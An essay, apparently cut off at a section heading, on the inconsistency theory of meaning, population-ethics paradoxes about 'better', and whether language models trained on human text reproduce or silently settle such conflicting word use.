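# What an AI learns from human usage when competence with value terms is inconsistent

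## How a competent speaker can be disposed to accept a contradiction

According to the inconsistency theory of meaning, some ordinary words have conflicting rules of use, so understanding such a word inclines a person to accept sentences that cannot all be true. Philosophers developed the theory for "true" and for vague words such as "bald" and "tall", and some have since applied it to value terms such as "good", "better" and "wrong". Large language models learn words from the way people use them. If people use a value term by conflicting rules, a model has no consistent pattern to copy. It might learn the conflicting rules, one consistent use of the word, or no stable use at all.

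### A word with two rules

Kevin Scharp, who defends the theory in his book *Replacing Truth* (2013), made up the word "rable" to show what such a conflict looks like. Two rules fix its meaning:

- "rable" applies to a thing if the thing is a table;
- "rable" disapplies to a thing (one must deny the word of it) if the thing is red.

Michael Deigan (2022), in *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents*, considers the word "rable", which has two rules. The first is that tables are rables, and the second is that red things are not. For most objects the rules don't conflict. A brown table is a rable, and a red couch is not. But a red table is a rable by the first rule and not a rable by the second, so anyone who follows both rules must either contradict herself or deny that there are red tables.

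If asked whether the word applies to a red table, she can keep quiet, ask why the other person wants to know, or go with whichever rule came to mind first. The word's meaning does not favour "yes" over "no", and she has not misunderstood anything. In *Interview with Kevin Scharp* (Grossi 2018), Scharp stresses that using a defective concept properly can still lead a person to believe a contradiction.

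The conflict between the two rules also depends on there being red tables, as Matti Eklund points out in *Inconsistency and Replacement*. In a town where every table was brown, people could use "rable" for generations without running into a contradiction. Scharp still counts the word as inconsistent. In a reply to critics of his book, he defines an inconsistent concept as one that has some false constitutive principles (Scharp 2018).

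A constitutive principle of a word, as the term is used here, is a sentence or rule that a speaker is disposed to accept because she is competent with the word. Competence is whatever a speaker needs to understand the word and use it with its ordinary meaning. She is disposed to accept a sentence or inference if she is ready to agree when someone puts it to her, and she can have that readiness even if she withholds agreement on reflection. An inconsistent term is a word whose constitutive principles cannot all be true, given the facts.

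Some real words may work like "rable". Deigan mentions "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. If the word applies to anyone of German nationality and disapplies to anyone who is not barbarous, then it both applies and disapplies to every German who is not barbarous, as "rable" does to a red table.

### The liar and the heap

Philosophers took the theory seriously because of two old paradoxes, not because of invented words. One is the liar paradox, which concerns a sentence A that reads "Sentence A is not true". If A is not true, then things are as A describes them, so A is true. If A is true, then things are as A describes them, so A is not true. The reasoning relies on the principle that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for any other sentence, which nobody questions in ordinary talk.

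Eklund's *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox* presents the sorites paradox with two premises. Someone 1,400 millimetres tall is not tall, and if someone *n* millimetres tall is not tall, then someone *n* + 1 millimetres tall is not tall either. Applying the second premise 1,500 times leads to the conclusion that someone 2,900 millimetres tall is not tall. Almost everybody agrees that the second premise is faulty. But in ordinary logic, rejecting it means accepting that at some point a single millimetre makes a person tall, which sounds like a misunderstanding of the word. Eklund explains this by proposing that the meaning of "tall" includes a principle of tolerance, according to which some small enough difference in height never matters to whether the word applies, although a large enough difference sometimes does.

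Unlike ordinary fallacies, these two arguments keep their appeal even after somebody finds the bad step. In his doctoral thesis, *Paradoxes and the Foundations of Semantics and Metaphysics* (2000), Eklund calls the untrue premise or invalid step in an argument its "culprit", and he holds that a paradox exerts "pull" when speakers' competence itself disposes them to accept the culprit. If he is right, it is no surprise that every proposed solution to the sorites leaves people dissatisfied, since any solution has to reject something that the meanings of the words support.

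The same idea explains why people waver over borderline cases. Eklund imagines a paint shop worker who is told to put typical red paint in the left corner, typical yellow paint in the right corner, and any two sufficiently similar jars in the same corner. If the shop stocks enough shades, nobody can follow all three instructions. The worker puts an orange jar on the right, notices how similar it is to a jar on the left, moves it, and then finds that the similar jars still on the right look misplaced.

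Other theories can explain the wavering too. Eklund grants that it does not count against logicians who keep the tolerance principle and block the paradox by changing the rules of reasoning. The objection he takes most seriously is that vagueness occurs throughout language, and it would be odd for so many words to carry such a peculiar principle. He answers in part that the rival theories become just as complicated once their defenders repair them. In reply to a different objection, he says that a thinker can reasonably prefer quick but dirty rules, which go wrong in a few special cases, to elaborate rules that never do. This at least suggests how an inconsistent term could survive in daily use.

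### What competence asks of a speaker

In the traditional sense, a sentence that is part of a word's meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true by virtue of meaning. If a false sentence can be part of a word's meaning, it must be so in a different sense. Eklund (2007), in *Meaning-Constitutivity*, therefore looks for that sense in the speaker's relation to the sentence. Being competent with the words in a sentence means standing in some mental relation to it, and the problem is to find out which one.

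Competence with "true" can't require believing the principle behind the liar paradox, because a logician who studied the paradox and stopped believing the principle would then no longer be competent with the word, which is absurd. This rules out the most obvious explanation of why competent speakers find the paradox compelling, which is that they believe the principle as part of their competence.

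A disposition to believe is a weaker requirement. The logician may still feel inclined to accept the principle but override the inclination. But it seems that somebody could lose even the inclination and still speak good English. A defender can answer that such a person uses the word with its ordinary meaning only by relying on other speakers, as Hilary Putnam did with "elm" in his famous example. Eklund thinks this answer might work but prefers not to depend on it.

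He proposes that a competent speaker can treat the constitutive principles in the right way, and he explains this by an analogy with orders. Suppose I decide to obey whatever you command, and your instructions turn out to be subtly inconsistent. When the conflict is plain to me and affects what I should do, I can still show that I am trying to obey, for instance by voicing my uncertainty or doing what seems closest to your intentions. Similarly, parents might tell a babysitter to put the lights out at nine and to let the children see the end of a film that finishes at twenty past. A babysitter who phones to ask, or who puts the lights out as soon as the film ends, is following the instructions as well as anyone could, while one who lets the children stay up until midnight has stopped following them.

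Eklund admits that he has no simple statement of what "the right way" is, and his account escapes counterexamples partly because it is so loose. The disposition account is easier to apply when testing a speaker, or a machine, because the tester can present the principle and see whether the subject agrees. The babysitter example adds a second test, which is to see what happens when the principles conflict.

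Scharp prefers an account based on entitlement rather than psychology. As Eklund describes it, a person has a concept when she is entitled to believe its constitutive principles, or would be if she had no evidence against them. Eklund replies that something about the speaker must still explain why she has this entitlement.

Another option is to identify competence with a theory of the language stored in a dedicated faculty of the brain. Eklund doubts that competence requires this, because Martians with a different psychology could presumably speak the same language as we do. A language model is much more like the Martians than like a human, so it helps that the accounts in terms of dispositions and treatment do not require a human brain.

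Crispin Wright worried that inconsistent rules cannot by themselves settle how to use a word, because any use can be made to fit them. Eklund agrees that a list of such rules would not be enough, but adds that speakers also have a sense of how much weight each rule carries. If so, a learner has to pick up the weights as well as the rules.

### Experts who reject the principles

Timothy Williamson denies that understanding a word ever requires accepting a particular sentence. He cites the logician Vann McGee, who published a purported counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". If any rule is constitutive of "if", this one is, yet nobody would conclude that McGee does not understand the word. Åsa Wikforss's *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* recounts another of Williamson's cases, an invented one. Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies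 that there is at least one F, and things he read on the internet have convinced him that there are no vixens. He therefore doubts that all vixens are vixens. Despite these strange opinions, he speaks English competently. Williamson adds that Peter does not even have a suppressed urge to agree that all vixens are vixens.

In reply, Eklund distinguishes what governs a person's use of a word from the person's theory about it. McGee may hold a mistaken theory about "if" and still draw the usual conclusions from it when he reads a train timetable, in which case his competence is not in doubt. If the theory does change how he uses "if", it is no longer obvious that he means what others mean by it, or that he does so without relying on them. In his later paper, Eklund adds that the people in these examples always have a special reason for rejecting the principle. If someone rejected modus ponens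 for no reason, it would be much more doubtful that he was using "if" in its standard sense. Perhaps, then, a competent speaker accepts the principle by default and gives it up only when something counts against it.

Wikforss takes a position between the two. She agrees with Williamson that understanding a word doesn't require accepting any particular sentence, and she finds it ad hoc to credit Peter with a blocked disposition when nothing he does is evidence of one. But she thinks Williamson goes too far in denying any connection between understanding and belief. In her view, understanding a word depends on the speaker's beliefs taken together, so someone with an eccentric belief can still understand the word if enough of their other beliefs are orthodox.

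A model that learns from text can inherit a conflict whether Eklund or Williamson is right. It learns from millions of writers, very few of whom reject a widely accepted principle as McGee does. If nearly all speakers readily accept each of several conflicting principles, their writing contains the conflict, whether or not understanding strictly requires acceptance. The dispute does affect how to describe a model that drops one of the principles for no reason. On Eklund's view, one may doubt whether the model still uses the word in its ordinary sense, while on Williamson's, it may be using the word in that sense to express an unusual opinion.

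### Whether words have constitutive rules at all

Herman Cappelen's objection is more radical. As Deigan presents it, the objection rests on a view that many philosophers share. On this view, a word's meaning is what it contributes to representing the world, and it gets that meaning from a messy web of causes and social practices, without any particular rules that every user must accept. If words have no constitutive rules, they have no inconsistent ones, and the case of "rable" could not occur in a language.

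Deigan accepts this general view of language but rejects the conclusion. In the usual version of the view, a predicate takes an object and returns the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which the predicate is true of that object. The actual world either belongs to that set or does not, so no object can both be a rable and not be one. Deigan's construction, which includes no rules of use, instead gives each sentence a pair of sets, (*T*, *F*), where *T* contains the worlds in which the sentence is true and *F* those in which it is false. *F* does not have to be the set of worlds outside *T*. Let *r* be some table. For the sentence "*r* is a rable", let *T* contain the worlds in which *r* is a table and *F* the worlds in which *r* is red. If *r* is in fact a red table, the actual world is in both sets, and the sentence is both true and false.

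This shows that a word could have an inconsistent meaning even if Cappelen is right about rules, but not that any English word has one. The construction also makes "*r* is a rable and *r* is not a rable" true, which Deigan acknowledges is awkward. Dialetheists, who believe that some contradictions are true, would welcome that result and see no defect in the word. Deigan prefers to say that such true contradictions exist but that a rational person should not keep the concepts that express them, though he concedes that he has no finished argument against keeping them. Eklund avoids the result because he holds that an inconsistent term can have a consistent semantic value (what the word contributes to the truth or falsity of sentences), the one that comes closest to making the term's principles true.

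### Vagueness, ambiguity, error and disagreement

Vague words have borderline cases, while inconsistent words have conflicting principles. Eklund thinks that vague words are typically inconsistent because of tolerance, but a word can have one feature without the other. "Rable" would be inconsistent even if "table" and "red" had sharp boundaries. "Has few children for an academic" seems vague but gives rise to no persuasive sorites, since the series would be only a few steps long. A third kind of word has no rule for some cases. Eklund imagines someone stipulating that a number is "nice" if it is below 13 and not nice if it is above 15. A speaker asked whether 14 is nice has no inclination either way because no rule covers it, whereas a speaker asked whether a red table is a rable has two conflicting inclinations because two conflicting rules apply.

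When a word is ambiguous, asking which sense the speaker meant resolves the apparent contradiction. "Banks lend money" and "banks do not lend money" can both be true if the second sentence is about riverbanks. Ambiguity can't explain the conflict in "rable", because both rules belong to its only sense. Some words are harder to classify. Hartry Field argued that "mass", as Newtonian physicists used it, was indeterminate between two quantities of modern physics, rest mass and relativistic mass, while Scharp lists it as an inconsistent concept.

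Plain mistakes go away with correction. In a well-known example of Tyler Burge's, which Wikforss discusses, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. When a doctor tells him that arthritis afflicts only the joints, he can easily drop the belief. But when someone has just worked through the sorites and rejected its second premise, each single millimetre still looks too small to matter.

Disagreement takes two people, each of whom may be entirely consistent. Of the four, it is the hardest to distinguish from inconsistency when a machine learns from pooled text. A million pages on which half the writers call an act wrong and half call it permissible look, in aggregate, much like a million pages by writers who are each inclined to say both. Telling the two apart requires evidence about individual speakers, for instance that the same person accepts each of two conflicting principles in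 one sitting.

### How a language model learns its words

A large language model starts out as a text predictor. It is a mathematical function, often with many billions of adjustable settings, that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. At each position, an algorithm shifts the settings slightly to make what the writer actually wrote next more probable. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next piece, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. After training on trillions of positions, the model can continue most texts roughly as a person might. Training has no separate penalty for falsehood or inconsistency, so if people regularly write something contradictory,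 a good predictor will regularly predict it.

A language model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, since a likely continuation of one question is another question. Developers therefore train the model further on human preferences. In the classic procedure, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people judge which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score, with higher scores for the sort of answer people tended to choose. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, and in others an AI system does part of the judging.

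### Three outcomes

Suppose a whole community uses the word "rable", and a model has learned the word from them. Here, the model counts as accepting a sentence if it outputs agreement when someone presents the sentence to it. Three outcomes are possible.

In reproduction, the model accepts what speakers accept, including contradictions, and rejects what they reject. In silent settlement, the model's verdicts fit one consistent approximation, which is a set of verdicts that can all be true together and that keeps most, but not all, of the inconsistent principles. Nothing in the model's output shows that a choice was made. In failure to settle, the verdicts are inconsistent with one another, don't match speakers' dispositions, and shift with irrelevant features of the question. The table gives typical answers for each outcome, assuming the model in the middle column has settled on "every table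 except the red ones".

| Question | Reproduction | Silent settlement | Failure to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every table a rable? | Yes | No | Varies with the phrasing |
| Can a red thing be a rable? | No | No | Varies with the phrasing |
| Is this red table a rable? | Yes after talk of furniture, no after talk of colour, if speakers waver that way | No, every time | Changes when the questioner swaps the order of the answer options |
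| Does the output mention a conflict? | About as often as speakers do | No | Perhaps now and then, without a pattern |

Reproduction and failure to settle can both make verdicts change, so the flip rate alone cannot distinguish them. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a verdict changes when someone rewords or repeats the question. A tester also has to identify what prompts the changes. The worker in the paint shop moves a jar because a similar jar has come into view, and similarity is part of the instructions. A model that changes its answer because "yes" now comes second in a list is responding to something outside the rules for the word. The tester therefore needs to compare the model's answers with those of human speakers asked the same questions in the same order.

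Silent settlement is harder to notice, because a model with steady, consistent verdicts looks like one that has understood the word. It shows only when someone tests the model on the constitutive principles one at a time and finds that it rejects one that speakers readily accept, such as "every table is a rable". The silence matters as well as the settlement. A model could settle openly by saying that the word's principles conflict over red tables and then stating which reading it will use, much as the babysitter telephones the parents before deciding about the film.

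## The case that "good" and "better" are inconsistent terms

"Rable" is an invented word and "Boche" is a slur, so neither gives much reason to think that ordinary value terms have conflicting rules. A detailed argument that "good" and "better" have such rules comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers in this field have found small sets of principles that seem obvious individually but cannot all be true.

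### Three worlds

Derek Parfit set out the best-known conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) has a version with three imaginary worlds. The numbers stand for welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for that person, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is superb.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
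|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The 100 million people of A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone who lives in A is a little better off in A+, and the 99 million extra people have lives worth living.

Z seems better than A+. The same 100 million people live in both. If we move from A+ to Z, one million of them lose 98 points of welfare each and the other 99 million gain 2 points each, so total welfare rises by 100 million points. Average welfare rises too, and the inequality disappears.

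But A seems better than Z. Everyone in A has a superb life, while everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. Parfit called the general form of the opposite view the "Repugnant Conclusion", that for any population of superb lives there is a better one made up of far more lives that are barely worth living.

These three comparisons conflict because "better" seems to be transitive, meaning that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Since Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, Z must be better than A. Nothing can be both better and worse than the same thing, so A cannot also be better than Z.

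Raising the original million from 100 to 101 lets Huemer claim that A+ is better than A. In Parfit's version they gain nothing, and the claim is only that A+ is not worse than A. "Not worse than" may fail to be transitive when things are hard to compare. For example, a music career may be no worse than a law career, and the law career no worse than the same music career with slightly higher pay, but the music career is worse than its higher-paid version. Huemer's comparisons all use "better", so they don't depend on "not worse than" being transitive.

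Huemer accepts that Z is better than A. Larry Temkin, in *Intransitivity and the Mere-Addition Paradox* (1987), gives up transitivity instead. He argues that different considerations may matter when we compare A with A+ than when we compare A with Z, so the comparisons need not be transitive. This is also hard to accept. Someone who says that Ann is taller than Bea, Bea taller than Cal and Cal taller than Ann seems not to have understood "taller", and many people would react the same way if "better" were used like this. So each response denies something that speakers are inclined to accept. We would expect this if "better" were an inconsistent term, but also if people simply had a false belief about very large populations.

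### Arrhenius's theorem

Christopher Cowie, in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, admits that the three-worlds argument is not enough to establish a flaw in the concept of goodness. Some of its background assumptions are questionable, and the Repugnant Conclusion may look less bad on reflection. He relies instead on Gustaf Arrhenius's six "impossibility theorems" about population ethics. In the sixth, first published in 2009, Arrhenius proves that the following five conditions are inconsistent. Each applies only when other things are equal.

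- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and the people in one are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then that population is better.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some amount of suffering, say a thousand lives of torment, such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding that suffering.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a tiny gain for one person does not justify unlimited losses for others. Suppose one person could rise from 20 to 21 only if many others fell from superb lives to barely worthwhile ones. If there are enough of those others, it is at least as good to leave things as they are.
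- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population exists already, adding some large group of superb lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of dreadful lives along with any number of barely worthwhile ones.
- Non-Elitism: it is acceptable to bring one person down slightly in order to raise enough people who are worse off. If one person is at 51 and sufficiently many are at 10, it is at least as good for all of them to be at 50.

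Non-Elitism is similar to the principle that favours Z over A+, but much weaker. Weak Quality Addition replaces the judgment that A is better than Z. It is harder to reject than that judgment, because anyone who rejects it must be willing to prefer dreadful lives, together with enough barely worthwhile ones, to any number of superb lives. The proof also relies on assumptions about how welfare is measured and on the transitivity of "at least as good as", so Temkin can still avoid its conclusion by denying transitivity.

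Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also hold that formal arguments have proved that we can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by giving up something else. Thomas (2016), however, argues in *Topics in Population Ethics* that vagueness about which outcomes are better offers a promising way to escape such theorems, or at least soften them. If he is right, "better" may not have the flaw that Cowie describes. But Eklund thinks that vague words are typically inconsistent, so "better" might still be inconsistent.

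### From a contradiction to a flawed concept

Cowie uses the theorem to defend moral error theory, the view that people who make moral judgments are trying to state truths and always fail. Most error theorists argue that morality presupposes something that does not exist, such as reasons for action that apply to people regardless of what they want. Cowie instead argues from a contradiction within morality. He finds a precedent in Henry Sidgwick, who worried in 1874 that rational egoism and utilitarianism were equally self-evident but incompatible.

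His argument runs as follows:

1. If the conditions in the theorem are not all true, then no moral claim is true.
2. The conditions are inconsistent, so they are not all true.
3. Therefore no moral claim is true.
4. People who make moral judgments are trying to state moral truths, so they are always in error.

The first step needs the most argument. If five conditions are inconsistent, at least one of them is false, but it doesn't follow that every moral claim is false. Cowie considers three ways to reach that further conclusion and rejects two of them.

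One option is to say that the conditions are as certain as anything in morality. If a trustworthy mathematician convinced you that you did not know that 1 + 1 = 2, you might reasonably conclude that you knew no mathematics. But the same reasoning about morality would show only that people lack moral knowledge, and there could still be moral truths that nobody knows. Another option is that the conditions explain all the other moral truths. Cowie thinks they are too specific for that, and even if people did treat them as basic, the right response would be to revise moral thinking rather than abandon it.

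He prefers to say that the conditions belong to the concept of goodness. If so, nothing can be good, for the same reason that nothing can be a round square. He draws on Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who argued in 2014 that some substantive moral truths, which they call "moral fixed points", are also conceptual truths. Their examples include that humiliating others simply for pleasure is wrong unless something outweighs it, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice.

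Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offer four markers of a conceptual truth, which they do not intend as a strict definition:

- it is necessarily true if it is true at all;
- if someone rejects it, that is a good reason to think they are not using the concept in question;
- its denial baffles competent speakers;
- it is a good candidate for something people can know just by understanding the concepts in it.

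The fixed points view was meant to support moral realism, but Cowie argues that it supports error theory instead, because Arrhenius's conditions have the four markers to the same degree as the fixed points. Egalitarian Dominance is his best example. It is hard to make sense of someone who agrees that one population is perfectly equal and that everyone in it is better off than anyone in another population of the same size, but who denies that it is better in any way that counts.

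Non-Elitism is less convincing, since most people would have to read it several times before they had any opinion about it. Cowie replies that the complexity is only in the wording. He takes one of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples, that it is wrong to satisfy a mild desire if this requires killing many innocent people, and rewrites it with variables for the people, the action and the strength of the desire. The result is just as hard to read. This reply is fair if the only issue is whether a complicated sentence can be a conceptual truth. It does less to show that "good" is an inconsistent term, since a speaker who cannot follow a sentence is not disposed to accept it. Competence would more plausibly dispose her to accept particular instances, such as the one with welfare levels 51, 50 and 10.

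### Objections and ways out

Critics of the fixed points view note that examining a concept cannot prove that something exists. The concept of God may include benevolence, but it follows only that God is benevolent if God exists. Similarly, the concept of wrongness may guarantee only that torturing the innocent is wrong if anything is. Cowie can accept this. If the existence of good things would make all five conditions true, and the conditions cannot all be true, then there are no good things.

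He also considers the objection that competent speakers disagree about morality, which they would not do if understanding the words were enough to reveal the answers. He replies that competence only puts a person in a position to recognise a conceptual truth, and that a bad theory or an untrustworthy guru may still prevent her from doing so. So someone who sees nothing wrong with burdening people because of their looks may understand "wrong" perfectly well and simply be immoral. This reply makes his view easier to defend but harder to test, because a speaker's rejection of a condition no longer counts as evidence against it.

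The objection Cowie finds hardest concerns the markers themselves. People are baffled by many things, including politicians' excuses and discoveries in physics, but the only relevant bafflement is the kind we feel when someone seems not to understand a word. We cannot recognise that kind without already having a view about what belongs to the word's meaning. The other markers have similar problems. He concedes that these problems make the case for moral fixed points unlikely to persuade anyone not already sympathetic.

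He does not reproduce Arrhenius's proof or defend its background assumptions, and he describes the theorem as a placeholder for any equally good example of inconsistent moral principles. He openly assumes that the conditions are extremely difficult to deny, that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, and that moral judgments are attempts to state truths. He allows that the argument might apply only to the goodness of outcomes and not to right and wrong, although Arrhenius has developed versions of the theorems about which actions are wrong.

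Dropping one of the five conditions would avoid error theory, but none is the obvious choice, and dropping a condition means calling it false, not just denying that it is part of the concept. Cowie doubts that rejecting Egalitarian Dominance would be any easier to believe than error theory. Another option is to accept several consistent sets of principles as equally good, each omitting a different condition. He thinks this is worse, because pluralism in ethics is attractive when the competing theories share a core that every reasonable person accepts, and here each theory denies part of that core.

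The remaining way to avoid the inconsistency is to replace "good" with a new word, "good\*", whose principles are stipulated to be consistent. Cowie does not think this solves the original problem, but admits he finds it hard to explain why. If he objects that the new concept is not a good one to use, its defender can reply that it is a good\* one. A model whose verdicts had come to follow one consistent approximation of "good" might in effect have made this replacement, although it would still print the word "good".

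Cowie argues that competence with "good" involves conflicting principles, and that nothing is therefore good. A person can accept the first claim without the second. Eklund would resist the second, since he thinks that "true" has conflicting principles and that people nonetheless say true things with it every day. An anonymous reviewer raised a similar worry about the concept of a king. Suppose that a king was once defined as someone appointed by God, and that the concept of God contained a contradiction. It would still seem true that the king had taxed imports. Cowie replies that speakers can pick someone out with a false description, as when they successfully refer to a man drinking water as "the man drinking the martini". Whether or not this reply works, only the first claim is needed to show that "good" is an inconsistent term.

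### Do people agree on what kind of claim a moral judgment is?

Don Loeb suspects a different kind of inconsistency in moral language. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" states a belief that can be true or false, as cognitivists hold, or expresses something else, such as disapproval, as non-cognitivists hold. Both sides usually claim to describe how ordinary people talk. Sayre-McCord reports in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* that Loeb guesses no coherent theory will fit what people do with moral words. Different speakers may use the words differently, and at least some may be committed both to there being objective moral facts and to there being none. Loeb calls this position "moral incoherentism", and he concludes that people who use moral language are not really talking about anything.

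In *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error*, Michael Gill discusses a related idea of Loeb's, which he calls the "variability thesis". According to the thesis, ordinary moral language contains both cognitivist and non-cognitivist elements, and there is no principled reason to treat either as primary. This could be true without any speaker being inconsistent, if one person always used "wrong" to state beliefs and another always used it to express disapproval. For "wrong" to be an inconsistent term, both elements would have to be part of a single speaker's competence with the word and incline her towards incompatible conclusions.

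Sayre-McCord replies that surveys of ordinary usage matter less than Loeb thinks. Suppose you wonder whether God exists, and someone shows you excellent evidence that most people now use "God exists" to mean that there is love and mystery in the world. You would need new words for your doubt, but you would have no less reason to doubt that there is an all-powerful creator. Similarly, he argues, philosophers are trying to explain what people do when they genuinely engage in moral thought, and people can use the word "wrong" without doing that. If many people turned out to use moral words incoherently, the right conclusion might be that fewer people think morally than we supposed. He allows that the evidence could still support some form of incoherentism.

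Sayre-McCord's reply defends the philosopher's topic more than the word itself. A philosopher can set aside speakers who don't use "wrong" in the relevant way, but a language model learns from everyone whose writing is in its training data, unless its developers filter some of them out. Sayre-McCord also notices that incoherentism could mean two incompatible things. Moral words might express an incoherent concept, as "round square" does, which would make them inconsistent terms. Or the muddle in people's usage might show that moral words express no concept at all, in which case they wouldn't be inconsistent terms.

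### What lay people accept

So far the evidence that people accept the conflicting principles comes mainly from philosophers reporting what seems obvious to them. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments in which 5,776 people answered questions about populations. Participants usually saw a welfare scale from −100 to +100 and were asked to assume that overcrowding and scarce resources would not be a problem.

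One experiment bears on the judgment that A is better than Z. About half of its 461 participants considered happy populations, comparing a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with a much larger, less happy one. They answered on a scale from 1 (the small civilisation is definitely better) to 7 (the large one is definitely better). Some were told to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard.

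| The larger civilisation | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants were therefore willing to trade some average happiness for a larger population, but not if the average fell to 50, even for a billion people. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably also prefer the small civilisation to an enormous one at +1, which would be closer to Z, though they did not ask participants about this case.

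Another experiment, with 482 participants, comes closer to the step from A to A+. Civilisation A had 1,000 people at +100. Civilisation B had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at +10, +50 or +90, who lived too far away for the two groups ever to meet. When the extra people were at +10, the average answer was 2.71 for gut reactions and 3.39 after reflection, so participants tended to prefer A. Other participants answered the same questions about misery. Their civilisation A had 1,000 people at −100, and B added 1,000 people who suffered slightly less. On average they preferred B, even when the extra people were at −90.

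Afterwards, Caviola and colleagues asked everyone whether, in general, it is good or bad to add new happy (or unhappy) people whose lives are less intensely happy (or unhappy) than the current average. Most answers conflicted with the overall verdicts on the cases. Participants rated adding happy people as good, with a mean of 4.85 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and adding unhappy people as bad, with a mean of 3.31. The conflict also occurred within individual speakers, since 27 per cent of participants in the happy condition and 35 per cent in the unhappy condition, about 150 people in total, contradicted their own verdicts on the cases.

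None of the nine experiments asked the same person to compare A with A+, A+ with Z, and A with Z. The results suggest that many people would be reluctant to call A+ better than A, because adding the 99 million people lowers average welfare from 100 to 2. But in the experiment the original 1,000 people gained nothing from the newcomers, while in A+ everyone from A gains a point, and that might change people's minds. People would probably prefer Z to A+, because Z has the same number of people and both a higher total and a higher average. In two further experiments, with 789 and 825 participants, people generally preferred the larger total when happy populations had equal averages, and the higher average when they had equal totals.

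Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, studied what people do when they notice such a conflict. Their 543 participants endorsed general principles of population ethics and judged particular cases. Those whose answers conflicted could withdraw the principle, change their verdict on the case, or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to withdraw the principle than to change the verdict. So if the general principles are constitutive of "better", people give them up fairly readily. But a person can withdraw a principle and still feel inclined to accept it, as the logician in the previous section did with the principle behind the liar paradox.

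### Competence or error?

A less dramatic explanation is that people are bad at thinking about large populations. On this view, "better" is a consistent term that people misapply in unfamiliar cases, much as they misjudge probabilities without having an inconsistent concept of probability.

There is some evidence for this. In the experiment with equal totals, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to calculate the total happiness of 4,000 people at +60. Only 35 per cent gave the right answer, 240,000, and roughly as many answered 60. In earlier research by Daniel Bartels, people preferred saving 225 out of 300 lives to saving 230 out of 900, though this preference weakened when they reflected. People may also judge a population as if it were a single life, where only the balance of good and bad matters. When asked how much happiness would make a world worth having, participants required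 about 76 per cent of its people to be happy, or each person to be happy about 75 per cent of the time.

But miscalculation cannot fully explain the conflict. When Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who had got the sums or the related questions wrong, the pattern of preferences stayed the same. Reflection made participants who considered happy populations more willing to add people, but their average score across the three cases rose only from 3.33 to 3.91. For unhappy populations the shift was smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the conflict may also come from how people understood the questions. Someone comparing two civilisations may judge each as a whole, while someone asked about adding people may think only about the people added.

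Even if the conflicting beliefs are sincere and stable, they may not be part of what "better" means. Eklund, in *Normative Concepts*, distinguishes a concept from a person's conception of the thing it stands for. Someone who grew up with friendly dogs and someone who was once attacked by a dog may have different theories of dogs but still share the concept of a dog. Similarly, two people might share the concept of "better" even if only one of them believes that adding happy people improves the world. The inconsistency would then lie in some people's beliefs about what is good, not in their competence with the word.

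Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations. If the conflict is an error, it should mostly disappear once people see the mistake, like the belief about arthritis in the thigh. If it comes from competence, each principle should remain tempting even to someone who has decided to reject it. An experimenter could show participants that their answers conflict, let them choose which principle to give up, and then ask how obvious it still seems. The experimenter could also ask similar questions using a word that is not evaluative. If people can easily tell that 100,000 crates of 50 grams of gold each contain more gold than 1,000 crates of 100 grams each, trouble with large numbers is unlikely to explain their answers about happiness.

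Nearly every competent speaker should be inclined to accept a constitutive principle. In the experiment on adding people, when the newcomers were at ±10, 40 per cent of participants chose the most extreme answer in favour of the better average and 7 per cent chose the most extreme answer in favour of the better total. This looks more like disagreement between speakers than a rule that everyone has learned. Egalitarian Dominance and transitivity are much stronger candidates for universal acceptance, but the two are consistent with each other. Cowie also needs the more complicated conditions to get a contradiction, and it is much less clear that competence with "better" disposes anyone to accept those.

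A more direct test would measure how people react when someone denies one of the principles. Participants could read about a woman who sincerely says that Z is better than A, and then decide whether she doesn't know what "better" means or knows what it means and has a mistaken opinion. For comparison, they could judge a man who says that some bachelors are married and another who says that eating meat is fine. If most people judge the woman as they judge the second man, then preferring A to Z is probably not part of competence with "better", even if they strongly disagree with her.

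## How a text predictor reproduces inconsistent usage

People's conflicting judgments about populations may come from competence with the word "better" or from mistakes. Either way, a language model learns from text that contains both sides of the conflict. In the first stage of training, the model learns only to predict text, and the best possible prediction of inconsistent usage is inconsistent. We should therefore expect the model to reproduce the inconsistency after this stage, though it can appear to have settled on one side if it misses the relevant context or if users see only its most likely answer.

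### The loss and its minimum

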